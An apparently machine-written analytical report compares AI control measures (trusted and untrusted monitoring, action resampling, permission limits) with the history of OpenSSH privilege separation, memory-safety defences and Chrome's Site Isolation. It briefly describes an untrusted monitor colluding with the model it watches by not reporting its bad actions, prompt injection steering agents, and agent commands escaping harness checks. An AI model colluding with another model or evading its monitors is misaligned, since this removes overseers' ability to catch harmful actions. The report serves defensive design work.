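# AI control measures as a sandbox layer around untrusted models: what software security history predicts about their deployment

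## The four measures and the range of costs they fall in

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools as well as producing text. A person gives it a task, such as fixing a bug in a program, and the model outputs a step to take, such as reading a file, running a command or opening a web page. The model cannot carry out the step itself. Ordinary software called the harness passes the task to the model, performs each step and returns the result, repeating this until the work ends. Everything an agent does to files, networks and accounts therefore goes through code that people control, rather than the model.

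That matters because deployers often cannot vouch for the model. It may misread a task and delete the wrong files. It may follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or message, an attack called prompt injection. Training may have left it with aims that its developers never intended. A capable model is "untrusted" when its deployers lack the evidence to take its good behaviour for granted, even if nobody has caught it doing anything wrong. A "trusted" model, usually a weaker one, is one that its deployers are confident will not deliberately work against them.

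Security engineers have long worked with untrusted components. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities propose treating the model as an operating system treats any process, by assuming nothing about how it behaves and enforcing the rules from outside. Under this approach, a rule that keeps a private file off the network should hold whether an attacker, a mistake or a misaligned aim led to the attempt to send it.

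*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that pursues the intended goals. The second limits the damage if the first fails, using access controls and monitoring, much as a company guards against an employee it has reason to doubt. The four measures below belong to the second line and do not change how the model is trained.

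### The measures

In trusted monitoring, a trusted model reviews the untrusted model's actions and can stop or report them. The trusted model is usually weaker, so monitoring works best where checking an action is easier than coming up with it.

Untrusted monitoring uses an untrusted model as the reviewer, often another copy of the model under review. This closes the gap in ability between the two, but deployers have no more reason to rely on the reviewer than on the model it reviews.

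Action resampling sets aside a suspect action and asks the model for another. Language models generally produce their output partly at random, so the second request can produce a different action. The task can then continue, whereas simply refusing the action might have ended it.

Permission limits are fixed rules on which files, networks, tools and credentials an agent may use. The harness or the operating system enforces them without considering why the agent made a request.

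The nonprofit Redwood Research introduced this research area as "AI control" and has developed it since. Its first paper on the subject, *AI Control*, was published in December 2023.

### Their relatives in software security

Permission limits have the longest history of the four measures. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, including least privilege, which gives each program and user only the access the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone has misused a privilege.

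Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counts least privilege among the staples of security practice, but writes that two of the other principles, simplicity and the checking of every access, "failed to thrive". Guidance on AI has also adopted least privilege. The companion report on agents in *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose steering committee includes members from universities, a Singapore government agency and an industry body, puts it first among ten principles.

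The usual way to apply the principle to a program is a sandbox. This is an environment, enforced from outside the program, that limits what the program can reach. In its glossary entry for *Sandbox*, NIST, the US standards agency, names the file system and the network as things a sandboxed application usually cannot access freely.

A sandbox depends on its trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the parts that must work correctly for its protection to hold. NIST's entry for the term covers hardware, firmware and software. "Trusted" here means "relied on", whether or not anyone has good reason to rely on those parts. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor in the TCB, but not the model. The reference monitor checks each request against the policy and permits or rejects it.

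| AI measure | Nearest relative | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Least privilege, enforced by a sandbox | A program's author can list its needs in advance; an agent's needs depend on the task and change as it goes |
| Trusted monitoring | Reference monitor | A reference monitor applies explicit rules; a model gives a judgement that can vary and that nobody can check against a specification |
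| Untrusted monitoring | Separation of privilege: two keys in different hands | Two copies of a model may share the same faults, or the reviewer may fail to report |
| Action resampling | Retrying a failed operation | A retry cures a passing fault; a model may have a lasting tendency towards the bad step |

Permission limits are the closest match because the mechanism can be identical. An operating system can block an agent from a folder in the same way it blocks any other program. The rules are harder to write for an agent. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions at installation. An agent has no developer who knows its task in advance, because the user sets the task in ordinary language, and the access it requires may only become clear halfway through. Another difficulty is that the operating system can record that a command wrote to a file,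 but not whether the write served the user's purpose.

Trusted monitoring fits the sandbox comparison even less well, because it puts a language model inside the trusted computing base. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be small and simple because a flaw that opens an unwanted access path does not show up in normal use, so somebody has to find it by inspecting the mechanism line by line. Nobody can inspect a language model that way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats model-based reviewers as an unsatisfactory substitute for fixed checks for this reason.

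The objection is sound, but a conventional reference monitor cannot apply a rule such as "do not share sensitive data", because the rule has no formal definition of "sensitive". The same paper suggests automatically translating such rules into a formal policy and verifying the translation, which it lists as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, a fallible reviewer is the only way for deployers to enforce such rules at scale. A reasonable compromise is to use fixed rules for whatever they can express and the model for the rest.

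It also matters whether the monitor can stop an action or only report it. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss report-only monitoring as "compromise recording" and compare it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get the papers but the owner will find out. They thought it was of limited use in computers because an intruder can often erase the traces.

The two-key comparison makes untrusted monitoring look safer than it is. Separation of privilege works because different people or organisations hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust opens the lock. Two copies of one model come from the same training, so they may fail on the same action. Shah and colleagues therefore want any safety argument based on supervision to hold even if a misaligned monitor colludes with the model it watches by not reporting its bad actions. Untrusted monitoring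 adds a component that nobody can vouch for to the trusted computing base. It can still be worth having, provided the two models do not fail on the same action, which deployers would have to measure.

### From a compiler setting to a rewrite

In software, the best documented evidence of how much trouble people will go to for a protection comes from memory corruption. Programs written in C and C++ can write outside the area of memory set aside for them, and attackers have used such errors for decades to take programs over. Defences have accumulated for just as long, and they range from very little trouble to adopt to a great deal.

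Vendors could switch on the three least demanding measures for everyone, without requiring application programmers to edit their source code. Stack cookies are random values that a compiler places next to the address a function will return to. If an overflow has altered the value, the program halts before it uses the address. Address randomisation loads code and data at unpredictable locations, so an attacker does not know where to find them. Non-executable memory marks regions as data, and the processor will not run anything in them.

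Rewriting the program in a memory-safe language, which rules out memory errors, is at the high end of the cost range. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of the field, calls this the most obvious solution but an unrealistic one. Billions of lines of C and C++ exist, and software such as operating systems needs low-level features that safe languages don't provide.

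The survey mainly examines why so few of the proposals in between ever reached users. It judges each defence on protection, cost and compatibility. Protection covers what kinds of attack the defence stops, how often it misses one, and how often it raises a false alarm, which matters because crashes in normal operation are unacceptable in production. Cost is chiefly slowdown, with extra memory a lesser concern. Compatibility covers whether programmers must modify source code, whether the protected program still works with unmodified libraries, and whether developers can protect one module at a time. According to the survey, most industry experts consider any defence that requires porting or annotating source code impractical.

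Szekeres and colleagues report that techniques that slow programs by more than roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption, and some in the industry put the limit at 5%. A selection from their comparison shows the basis for this limit. In the selection, a shadow stack keeps a second copy of return addresses for comparison, and control-flow integrity checks that each jump in a program goes to a permitted destination.

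| Protection | Average slowdown | Worst slowdown | In use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation, usual form | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack cookies | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Shadow stack | 5% | 12% | No |
| Address randomisation of the main program, 32-bit machines | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity, original version | 16% | 45% | No |
| Full memory safety, added by the compiler | 116% | 300% | No |

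Developers measured most of the slowdowns for their own protections, on different machines and test programs, so the figures are rough. Even so, the table supports a limit stricter than 10%. Every protection in use had an average slowdown of about zero, and a shadow stack with a 5% slowdown was not in use.

Two comparisons in the survey are more informative than the limit itself. Most Linux distributions randomised the addresses of libraries, which did not slow programs, but left the main program at a fixed address because moving it slowed 32-bit machines by about a tenth. The technique and the vendors were the same in both cases, and only the slowdown differed. The survey describes the slowdown from control-flow integrity as tolerable and attributes its lack of deployment to compatibility problems. Protected programs did not work properly with unprotected libraries, and developers could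 not easily protect modules separately. This evidence suggests that a small slowdown was necessary for deployment but not sufficient.

Vendors chose protections for ease of adoption rather than effectiveness. The survey reports that real attacks had defeated every protection then in general use, and it rates stack cookies and their close relatives the weakest of all.

In *SoK: On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026) call the survey seminal but object to its layered model of an attack. They argue that it forces defences into categories they do not fit and treats exploitation as mostly linear, when real attackers return to earlier steps and build on what they have learned. They focus on fragility, meaning that a defence fails when an assumption about its surroundings stops holding.

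One of their examples is that basic memory protections have been standard on ordinary processors for over two decades, yet Nvidia's graphics processors still lack them. A protection therefore takes little extra work to adopt on a platform whose makers have already built it in. Another example is that replacing parts of a hardened C or C++ program with Rust, a memory-safe language, can open a security gap that neither the hardening nor Rust has alone. Jacobs and colleagues also now list control-flow integrity among the "common" defences, alongside the three low-overhead ones, whereas in 2013 it was undeployed and had moderate overhead. Szekeres and colleagues had asked for protections to be built into the widely used compilers, where the compatibility problems could be solved once for everybody. A change of that kind would explain the wider adoption, though other explanations are possible.

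This evidence applies to AI only in part. The 2013 survey deliberately leaves out sandboxes and permissions because its subject is how to keep a trusted program from being taken over. The 10% line will not carry over either, because it comes from defences that slow down every user's processor, whereas an agent spends much of its time waiting for a model to answer. The pattern behind the figure might still hold, with near-zero overhead as the first requirement and compatibility as a separate one.

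### Integration cost in five parts

Integration cost is the engineering, upkeep, delay and lost compatibility involved in fitting a protection to a working system. A single number leaves out too much, as control-flow integrity shows, so this report divides the cost into five parts, which are enough to compare quite different cases. It scores the first four as low, medium or high and records the fifth as a name.

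- Code changed. A setting or a recompilation is low. New code at one boundary of the system is middling, and redesigning the program around the protection is high.
- Running cost. For conventional software this is slowdown, with 5% and 10% as rough dividing lines. For agents it is extra model calls, the money they cost, and the time a user waits.
- Broken compatibility. This counts what stops working: libraries, tools, whole kinds of task. False alarms belong here, since to the user a wrongly blocked action and a broken feature look the same.
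- Upkeep of rules. Somebody has to write the policy and keep it current as the work changes.
- Who pays. A processor maker, an operating system vendor, the maker of a harness, each company that deploys it, or the user in time and attention.

The first three measures closely follow the criteria of Szekeres and colleagues. The fourth, upkeep, is not among their criteria, and it matters little for memory protections because a rule such as "a function must return to where it was called from" is the same for every program and never goes out of date. Upkeep matters more for access rules. Saltzer and Schroeder observed in 1975 that it is fairly easy to design for a fixed statement of who may use what, and that the complexity comes from changing it, especially when running programs request the change. An agent needs such a change when it discovers halfway through a task that it needs another folder.

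Upkeep also conflicts with compatibility. The same 1975 paper recommends denying access by default and listing the exceptions, because a mistake in such a list blocks something legitimate and people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through unnoticed. This advice is sound, but it means that the safer design interrupts users' work whenever the list omits something they need.

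The fifth part matters because the burden and the benefit can fall on different people. When a compiler maker builds in stack cookies, a few engineers do the work once and millions of programs gain. When a protection needs each deployer to write a policy, the total effort may be far greater, even if each deployer's share looks modest. Stack cookies score low on the other four parts, and the burden falls on the compiler maker. Rewriting a program in a safe language scores high on code changed, and the program's own developers bear the burden.

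### Why the AI measures should fall in between

The hypothesis is that measures that need engineering but leave training alone fall between those two ends. They avoid the most demanding step, remaking the untrusted component. Retraining a model until its good behaviour is beyond doubt would be like rewriting software in a memory-safe language, but harder, because such a language removes a class of error by design and no known training method does that. Shah and colleagues expect some flaws to remain after training even if all goes well.

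Deploying the measures also takes more than turning on a setting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that system-level controls can require engineering work, reduce performance and make agents less useful. Tool calls already pass through the harness, so deployers can add a check there with moderate code changes. But one command can start other programs whose actions don't pass through the harness, and preventing that bypass requires work in the operating system. Permission limits will block some legitimate tasks, and their rules need upkeep that memory protections never needed.

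Deployers can adjust running cost more freely than the other costs. If producing one action costs 1, a reviewer that costs *m* per action and checks a share *s* of all actions adds *s* × *m*. If the harness also requests one replacement for a share *f* of actions, and the reviewer checks each replacement, the added cost rises by *f* × (1 + *m*).

Some invented figures show the range. If a full copy of the model reviews actions at half the cost of producing them (*m* = 0.5), reviewing every action adds 50% to the cost of production. Reviewing one in ten adds only 5%, but leaves the other nine unreviewed. Shah and colleagues suggest having a cheap monitor review every action and pass the most suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor. If the first monitor adds 3% and passes one action in twenty-five to the full copy, the total is again 5%, but every action gets at least a quick review. Replacing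 one action in a hundred would add 1.5% if the full copy checks the replacement. None of these savings reduces the work of building the review into the harness, or the delay when an action has to wait for a verdict.

The hypothesis is a little too easy to satisfy. Almost anything that is neither free nor a complete rewrite lies "in between", so that position alone predicts nothing. The hypothesis is useful only if the five scores are similar across cases that otherwise have little in common, and if they partly explain who adopted a protection and how long it took. OpenSSH, which split a login program into a privileged and an unprivileged part, the Chrome browser's sandbox, and the sandbox that OpenAI built for its coding agent Codex on Windows are different enough to make that a fair test. The hypothesis would be wrong about a measure that a vendor could turn on for every agent with no changes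 and no complaints, or about one that forced developers to redesign the agent.

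## OpenSSH: a small privileged part and a large unprivileged one

OpenSSH is a free program for logging in to another computer over a network. Its server, sshd, comes standard with Linux and macOS. On these systems the root account can read and change everything, and until 2002 sshd ran as root for the whole of every session. It needed root's powers for tasks such as checking a password, proving the server's identity with a secret key, or opening a terminal for the user. The same process also decoded whatever strangers sent it over the internet, so a programming error almost anywhere in it could give someone who had never logged in control of the whole machine.

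In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe how they used privilege separation in OpenSSH, splitting the program so that a small part holds the special access and the rest must send it requests for anything that needs that access. They argue that an outside sandbox would have been a poor substitute because it cannot detect whether a user has logged in. It would have to allow everything that any logged-in user might do, so an intruder could do all of it too.

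### How the split works

When a connection arrives, sshd starts a process that keeps root privileges and acts as the monitor. The monitor starts a second process, the child, which gives up those privileges. The child limits its file system to an empty directory where it cannot create files, and switches to a user ID that nothing else uses. From then on, the child handles all the network data. When it needs something only root can do, it sends the monitor a numbered request over a private channel.

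Most requests are for information, such as whether a password is correct, but a few are for an object. For example, only root can create a terminal, so the monitor creates and opens one, then passes it to the child. The child can use that terminal but cannot open anything else.

The monitor keeps a table of the requests it will accept, and the entries in force change as the login proceeds.

| Stage | What the child may request | What the monitor returns |
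|---|---|---|
| Connection opens | Numbers for setting up encryption, once; a signature, once | The numbers, from a file the child cannot open; the signature |
| Encryption is working | A check of the username, once | Whether the name is valid |
| Username checked | Checks of a password or a login key | Yes or no |
| User logged in | A terminal; fresh numbers and signatures when the encryption keys change | An open terminal; the numbers and signatures |

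If the child makes a request that the current stage does not allow, the monitor shuts down and the session ends. The short list of allowed requests leaves an intruder who has taken over the child very little to try. It also makes the privileged code easier to check. Provos, quoted by Dyck (2002) in *GeekSpeak*, wrote that such a small set of states makes that code "easy to reason about".

The monitor also determines whether a login has succeeded. The child passes on the password, but it has no request that means "this user is now logged in". If a login method uses a challenge, the monitor stores the challenge it issued and checks the user's answer against it.

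The signature request was designed with the same caution. At the start of a connection, the server proves its identity by signing a digest of what the two sides have exchanged. If the monitor gave the child the secret key, an intruder in the child could use it to pose as the server until the owner replaced the key. The monitor does the signing instead, so the intruder can obtain one signature during login but not the key. The developers were still extending this rule in August 2026. OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) limited each key to one signature when a client asks the server to prove which keys it holds.

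The hardest step comes just after login, when the child should take on the user's rights. Unix has no portable way for a process without root's powers to change its identity, so the child saves its state, including encryption keys, packet counters and buffered data, and exits. The monitor then starts a new child under the user's identity, which continues from the saved state. The new child unpacks the data, not the monitor, so corrupted data cannot harm the monitor. "Exporting state is messy," Provos and colleagues write, and compression was the worst part, because decoding each packet depends on all the packets before it. They had to write a special memory allocator to transfer that history to the new child.

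Everything that crosses the boundary needs checking. Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) call this a key problem in *SoK: Software Compartmentalization*, their survey of a technique that few programs have adopted. If the privileged side checks badly, the unprivileged side can get it to misuse its powers, a fault known as a confused deputy. Provos and colleagues relied on strict checks, few request types and careful auditing of the interface. These checks need continuing work. In July 2026, 24 years after the first version with privilege separation, OpenSSH's *release 10.4* (2026) tightened the checks on state passed between the separated processes.

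### Costs and benefits

The split required changes to about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines, or 2%. Many of these changes only wrapped an existing function call. The monitor and the code for moving state added about 3,000 lines, or 7%. Provos and colleagues also had to clean up the interfaces between parts of the program, which they consider a benefit because the result was easier to understand and audit.

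Privilege separation slowed OpenSSH too little to notice. On a laptop of the time, a login with compression took 0.777 seconds with separation and 0.775 without, a difference well within the measurement error. The largest gap in the four tests was under 1%. File transfers hardly changed, since bulk data never passes through the monitor. OpenSSH's *README.privsep* (2005) warns administrators that each login needs an extra process.

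In return, about two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, and 75% of OpenSSH's own code ran without privilege. If bugs are spread evenly, two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra powers, although Provos and colleagues call this a "back of the envelope" estimate. The privileged part was not that small. The monitor itself took up 900 lines, but the privileged side came to about 8,400, nearly half of them in a cryptographic library.

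The paper's record of actual bugs is better than the estimate. It discusses five that separation would have contained:

- an integer overflow in a function that processes network packets, which was there to detect an attack;
- an off-by-one error in the code for channels, the separate streams within a connection;
- a memory error in zlib, an outside compression library, which no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found;
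- an error in passing on tickets for Kerberos, a network login system;
- an error in challenge-response login.

Only users who had already logged in could exploit the channel and Kerberos bugs, but anyone who could connect could exploit the other three. The last two bugs on the list were unknown when the developers built the separation, so they test it better. Five bugs chosen by the designers are a small sample, but it makes sense that all five were in the child's code, because the child receives hostile data first.

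Even when a bug was contained in the child, an intruder could still open network connections to nearby machines, collect some information about the system, or use up its resources. Provos and colleagues suggested adding an outside sandbox to limit this, and OpenSSH later put one around the child by default.

### From option to requirement

Provos (2002) announced the privilege separation project in March 2002, in *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*. OpenSSH added privilege separation as an experimental option in *release 3.2.2* (2002) on 16 May and made it the default in *release 3.3* (2002) on 21 June. Three days later, the developer Theo de Raadt publicly warned of an unpublished bug, the challenge-response error in the list above. He said that attackers could not exploit it on servers with privilege separation turned on, and urged everyone to upgrade at once. The developers may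 well have known about the bug when they changed the default, though the release notes give no reason for the change.

Solar Designer (2002), in *Upcoming OpenSSH vulnerability*, quotes the warning and reports that Openwall, a security-minded version of Linux, had new packages out the same day. Openwall was an easy case because it had already separated its other internet services, but the upgrade was harder elsewhere. De Raadt admitted that some systems had lost compression and that PAM, the add-on login modules many of them use, was "causing major headaches". The new server also did not work properly without its own user account and an empty directory. In the mailing-list thread *OpenSSH 3.3 released* (2002), one administrator was glad to have turned on telnet, an older login service, as another way to log in and restart the server.

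Separation stayed optional until March 2017, when OpenSSH's *release 7.5* (2017) made it mandatory after almost 15 years as the default. Vinschen (2017), in *Announce*, passed on a report that the change had stopped people from running a personal server from an ordinary account, because the server now required the special user.

The developers then began dividing sshd into separate programs. Until then the monitor and the child had run the same program, so each carried code that only the other needed. OpenSSH's *release 9.8* (2024) split off a small program that only listens for connections, and removed the remaining support for turning privilege separation off. OpenSSH's *release 10.0* (2025) moved the login code into its own program. According to Miller's *Splitting sshd* (2024), the eventual aim is to keep all privileged code in separate programs from all unprivileged code.

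Compatibility has delayed the last steps. Until July 2026, the sandbox around the child on Linux could fail open. If it could not start, the server logged an error and carried on without it, which the developers allowed because some systems lacked the necessary features. Since release 10.4, the server stops instead (it fails closed). On a few old platforms that still cannot support the full split, the process that serves a logged-in user keeps root's powers. Help Net Security's *OpenSSH 10.6 enables a post-quantum signature algorithm, so experimental keys need replacing* (2026) reports that the developers have disabled two features on those platforms and will drop them altogether if nobody finds an alternative.

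On the five-part scale, OpenSSH scores medium for code changed and low for running cost. Broken compatibility was low for most users and medium for those with unusual systems. Upkeep of rules is low, since administrators have no policy to write and the table changes only when the program does. The project's own developers bore most of the burden, and the people who package OpenSSH for each operating system bore the rest. The first stage, from announcement to default, took only three months, probably because the people who wrote the protection also controlled the default. Removing the option to turn it off took far longer, because that meant ending support for the last users whose systems were incompatible.

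The same team has still not separated the client, the part of OpenSSH that a user runs to connect to a server. Miller (2026) writes in *Call for testing* that there is some desire to do it, "but it is a *lot* of work". The benefit is also smaller, since the client normally runs with the user's own rights rather than root's.

### When the bug is in the privileged part

In July 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a server as root without logging in. Privilege separation could not prevent this because the flaw was a timing error in sshd's privileged code. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, notes that this code runs without a sandbox.

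Qualys' *Remote Unauthenticated Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH Server (regreSSHion)* (2024) traces the flaw to a bug that the developers fixed in 2006 and accidentally reintroduced in October 2020. Qualys found more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers on the internet. OpenSSH's developers said that exploiting the flaw took six to eight hours of continuous connections on average, under laboratory conditions and on older 32-bit systems.

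A week later, Solar Designer (2024), in *CVE-2024-6387*, disclosed a related timing error in the unprivileged child process of versions that Red Hat had modified. The two bugs allow something close to a controlled comparison because they were of the same kind and in the same program. He rated the immediate impact of the second as lower because the child process has fewer privileges. Privilege separation reduces the damage from a bug in the unprivileged code but not from one in the privileged code, which is a reason to keep shrinking the privileged code.

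Separation also cannot help when a check gives the wrong answer. After release 10.6, which came out in October 2026, the project issued an urgent fix for a flaw that let attackers bypass the password check on some Linux systems. The cause lay outside OpenSSH, according to Linuxiac's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 Released to Fix Critical Password Authentication Bypass*. If the code that checks passwords accepts a wrong one, even a perfectly separated server will let the intruder in by the normal route.

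### The agent as the child

An AI agent and its harness already have roughly this structure, with the model as the child and the harness as the monitor. Agent developers therefore avoid the most awkward part of the work, which for OpenSSH's developers was splitting a working program in two.

Several of OpenSSH's techniques should transfer to AI agents. A harness can hold an access token and contact the outside service on the agent's behalf, as the monitor does with signatures. A prompt injection might then trigger an unwanted call, but it could not steal the token. The harness can also change what it allows as the task proceeds, for example by cutting off the network once the agent has opened a private file. It can check whether the user approved a step instead of relying on the model's report. Developers can also divide the agent itself, using one model to plan and another to read untrusted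 data.

OpenSSH is a poor guide to what a coding agent's monitor has to decide. OpenSSH's monitor handles a short, fixed list of requests and can compute the answer to nearly all of them, such as whether a password matches. A coding agent's typical request is to run a command, which can do almost anything a computer can do. The same command to delete a folder may be exactly what the user wanted or a disaster, so a table of permitted commands can't determine whether to allow it. A person or another model has to judge, and either will sometimes be wrong.

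Refusals also work differently. The same developers wrote both halves of sshd, so a properly working child never makes a request out of turn, and the monitor can safely treat such a request as a sign of attack and end the session. But agents doing honest work routinely request actions the sandbox does not allow. A harness that ended the task each time would be useless, so it needs a way to handle these escalation requests. Whoever or whatever grants them becomes part of the trusted computing base.

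The most important difference is that an agent running under its user's account has that user's rights from the start, and much of the harm it could do, such as destroying work or leaking a private document, is within those rights. OpenSSH's child gets all of the user's rights only after the user has logged in, and the monitor then does not check which files it deletes. Provos and colleagues could accept this because an intruder at that stage is normally someone entitled to do those things anyway. Copying OpenSSH's design would protect the machine and the harness's secrets from the agent, but protecting the user's files takes permission limits narrower than the user's own rights, and a reviewer for the actions those limits still allow.

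## Chrome: sandboxed pages and one process per site

Most web pages contain code written by strangers, and a browser has to parse the page and run the code without knowing whether either is hostile. Until 2008 most browsers did this in a single process with the user's own rights, so a bug in the image decoder could let a web page read private files or install software.

Chrome, which Google released that year, split the process in two. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, compares the design to privilege separation in sshd. (Chromium is the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome.) Ten years later Google finished a second split, which separated websites from each other and took far more work.

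### The 2008 sandbox

Chrome's unprivileged half, the renderer, turns a web page into a picture. It contains the HTML parser, the JavaScript interpreter and the image decoders, which are complicated and have a long record of security bugs. The privileged half, the browser process, handles files, the network, saved passwords and on-screen windows. It passes web content to a renderer and copies the resulting picture to the screen. Barth and colleagues treat the renderer as a black box, much as a harness has to treat a language model.

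Chrome's designers kept risky work out of the privileged browser process even where that was awkward. To show a website's small icon, for example, the browser process downloads the file but sends it to a renderer for decoding, and the renderer returns plain pixels.

Chrome's first sandbox used existing Windows features. Each renderer ran with a security token (a record of a process's rights) that failed almost every access check, and Windows limited the renderer's ability to start other processes. But USB sticks often used an old file system with no access rules, so a hijacked renderer could read and change whatever was on them. Plug-ins such as Flash also ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights, because existing plug-ins and the sites that relied on them might have stopped working inside it.

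File uploads needed a finer rule, because a page must be able to send the file a user wants to attach to an email, but a hijacked renderer must not be able to send any others. The designers treated the user's choice of file as permission instead of adding a confirmation prompt. The browser process itself shows the window for choosing a file, which the user has to do anyway, and that renderer can then upload the chosen file until it closes. A harness could likewise treat dragging a folder into a task as permission to access that folder, which would leave people with fewer prompts to approve without reading.

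To estimate the benefit, Barth and colleagues took the flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008 and worked out whether each would have been in Chrome's renderer or its browser process. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (70%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have limited the damage. Another 11 would have been in the browser process, and the researchers could not classify the remaining five. More sandboxing would not have helped with eight of the 11, because they came from careless checks on requests that the browser must eventually make to the operating system. Chrome's designers made these estimates themselves, using bugs in other browsers and assuming that attackers could not escape the sandbox.

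The privileged half was also large, at about 700,000 lines against the rendering engine's million. OpenSSH's privileged side had 8,400.

The design's main weakness was that it did not protect websites from each other, although it protected the computer from the web. Only the renderer enforced the same-origin policy, the rule that a page from one site cannot read another site's data. The browser process gave every renderer the rights of "the web" as a whole, so an attacker who took over one could collect every saved password and the cookies that kept the user logged in to each site.

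Before release, Barth and colleagues found a bug that illustrates the difference. A library for reading XML files let a page load documents from elsewhere. The browser process blocked access to files on the user's disk, but it fetched requested pages from other websites.

Chrome's original designers deliberately did not isolate sites from each other. Several research browsers had already isolated sites, but they broke existing pages or required too much of site owners and users. Tahoma, for example, required each site's owner to publish a list of the addresses that belonged together, and the user had to approve each site.

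### One process per site

Chrome often ran different tabs in different processes, but it ran a page's frames (smaller pages embedded in it, often from other sites) in the same process as the page itself. An attacker could therefore embed a page from the victim's bank and load the bank's data into a process that was already running the attacker's code.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google closed this gap by locking each renderer to a single site. A "site" means a registered domain and its protocol, so https://mail.example.com and https://shop.example.com count as one site. Separating subdomains would have been safer, but it would have broken the up to 13.4% of page loads that used an old feature letting subdomains of the same site access each other's pages.

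Frames were the hardest part, because code throughout the browser relied on a whole page being in one process. To find a word on a page, for example, the renderer used to search each frame in turn. Now the browser process has to combine results from several renderers, without revealing to one site whether the word appears in another. Google's engineers had to make similar changes to printing, spellchecking, zooming, screen reader support and dozens of other features. Each renderer also keeps placeholders for the frames it no longer holds, and the browser process relays the few kinds of message that sites may send each other.

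Separate processes were not enough, because pages can load images and scripts from any site. A hostile page could request the user's bank statement as if it were an image. Nothing would appear on screen, but the statement would already be in the page's process. Chrome therefore uses a filter, Cross-Origin Read Blocking, to keep HTML, XML and JSON from other sites out of each renderer, since private data is usually in these formats.

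Many servers label their files wrongly, so a filter that relied on the labels alone would have blocked 20% of responses, including scripts that pages need. Chrome also checks the start of each file and blocks it only if the contents match the label, which reduces the share of responses blocked to under 1%. In doubtful cases it lets the file through. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite, denying by default, but most users would have abandoned a browser that broke a fifth of responses.

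The last component is a set of checks in the browser process, which tracks the site each renderer belongs to and refuses requests for any other site's cookies, passwords or stored data. Like OpenSSH's monitor, the browser process can treat a forbidden request as a sign of attack and shut the renderer down.

An agent that reads a stranger's web page and the user's bank statement in one conversation is like a browser that loads two sites in one process, with no enforced boundary between the stranger's instructions and the user's data. Site Isolation was feasible because websites seldom need to read each other's pages. Many agent tasks require mixing sources, such as checking a supplier's website against a private contract, so strictly separating them would break much more.

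### The price of the second split

The work took five years. About 350 people changed or added some 450,000 lines in total, though 20 of them made 72% of the individual changes. In the lecture *Chrome Security / Site Isolation & Spectre*, Reis (2019) put Chrome's size at more than 5 million lines of C++, so the project affected at most 9% of the code. OpenSSH's developers also changed or added about 9% of its code, but the Chrome project involved over a hundred times as many lines. The share of code affected is therefore a poor guide to how much work a protection needs.

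Reis and colleagues measured the new design's overhead on real users' Windows computers over two weeks in October 2018, comparing equal groups with and without it. "Heaviest use" in the table is the 99th percentile. The two times are 25th percentiles, meaning a quarter of page loads were faster.

| Measure | Without isolation | With isolation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderer processes, heaviest use | 35.0 | 52.7 | 51% |
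| Total memory, median | 610 MB | 685 MB | 12% |
| Total memory, heaviest use | 5,777 MB | 6,274 MB | 9% |
| Time until a page's content appears | 457 ms | 467 ms | 2% |
| The same, when going back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms | 28% |

Memory use grew much less than the number of processes because the same work was spread over more, smaller processes. The engineers also reduced the overhead by letting frames from the same site share a process, even across tabs, starting new processes while the browser waits for the network, and keeping a spare process ready. Going back or forward slowed down the most because those pages often load from the computer's own storage, so there is no network wait during which to start a process.

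The overhead looked worse in laboratory tests. When Reis and colleagues loaded single pages with nothing else open, one page that needed ten processes used 89% more memory. Anyone who judged the project by such tests might well have dropped it. A monitor for AI agents could be dropped for the same reason if its developers measure the overhead only on the tasks that trigger the most reviews.

The change caused fewer compatibility problems than its size would suggest. Google received about 20 reports of bugs in the new code and fixed most of them. Some pages relied on frames updating to their new size immediately, which no standard guaranteed, so Google told their developers how to adapt. Browser extensions took more effort because some fetched data from other sites in a way that weakened the filter. Chromium's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) reports that work with extension authors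 had reduced the share of users with such extensions from 14% to 2%.

On the five-part scale, Site Isolation scores high for code changed, medium for runtime overhead because it uses more memory, and low for broken compatibility. It also scores low for rule upkeep by users and website owners, because the same rule applies to every site. The high score for code changed counts against the hypothesis that such protections impose moderate burdens. Site Isolation is closer to a redesign than to a check at one boundary, yet it reached almost every desktop Chrome user.

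### Spectre and the decision to launch

Google introduced the new design in stages. According to Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document*, Chrome 56 first used separate processes for frames to keep web content away from extensions, which have more rights than ordinary pages. This affected only about 1% of page loads. In December 2017, Chrome 63 let companies turn on isolation for their staff, and early users reported at least 24 problems.

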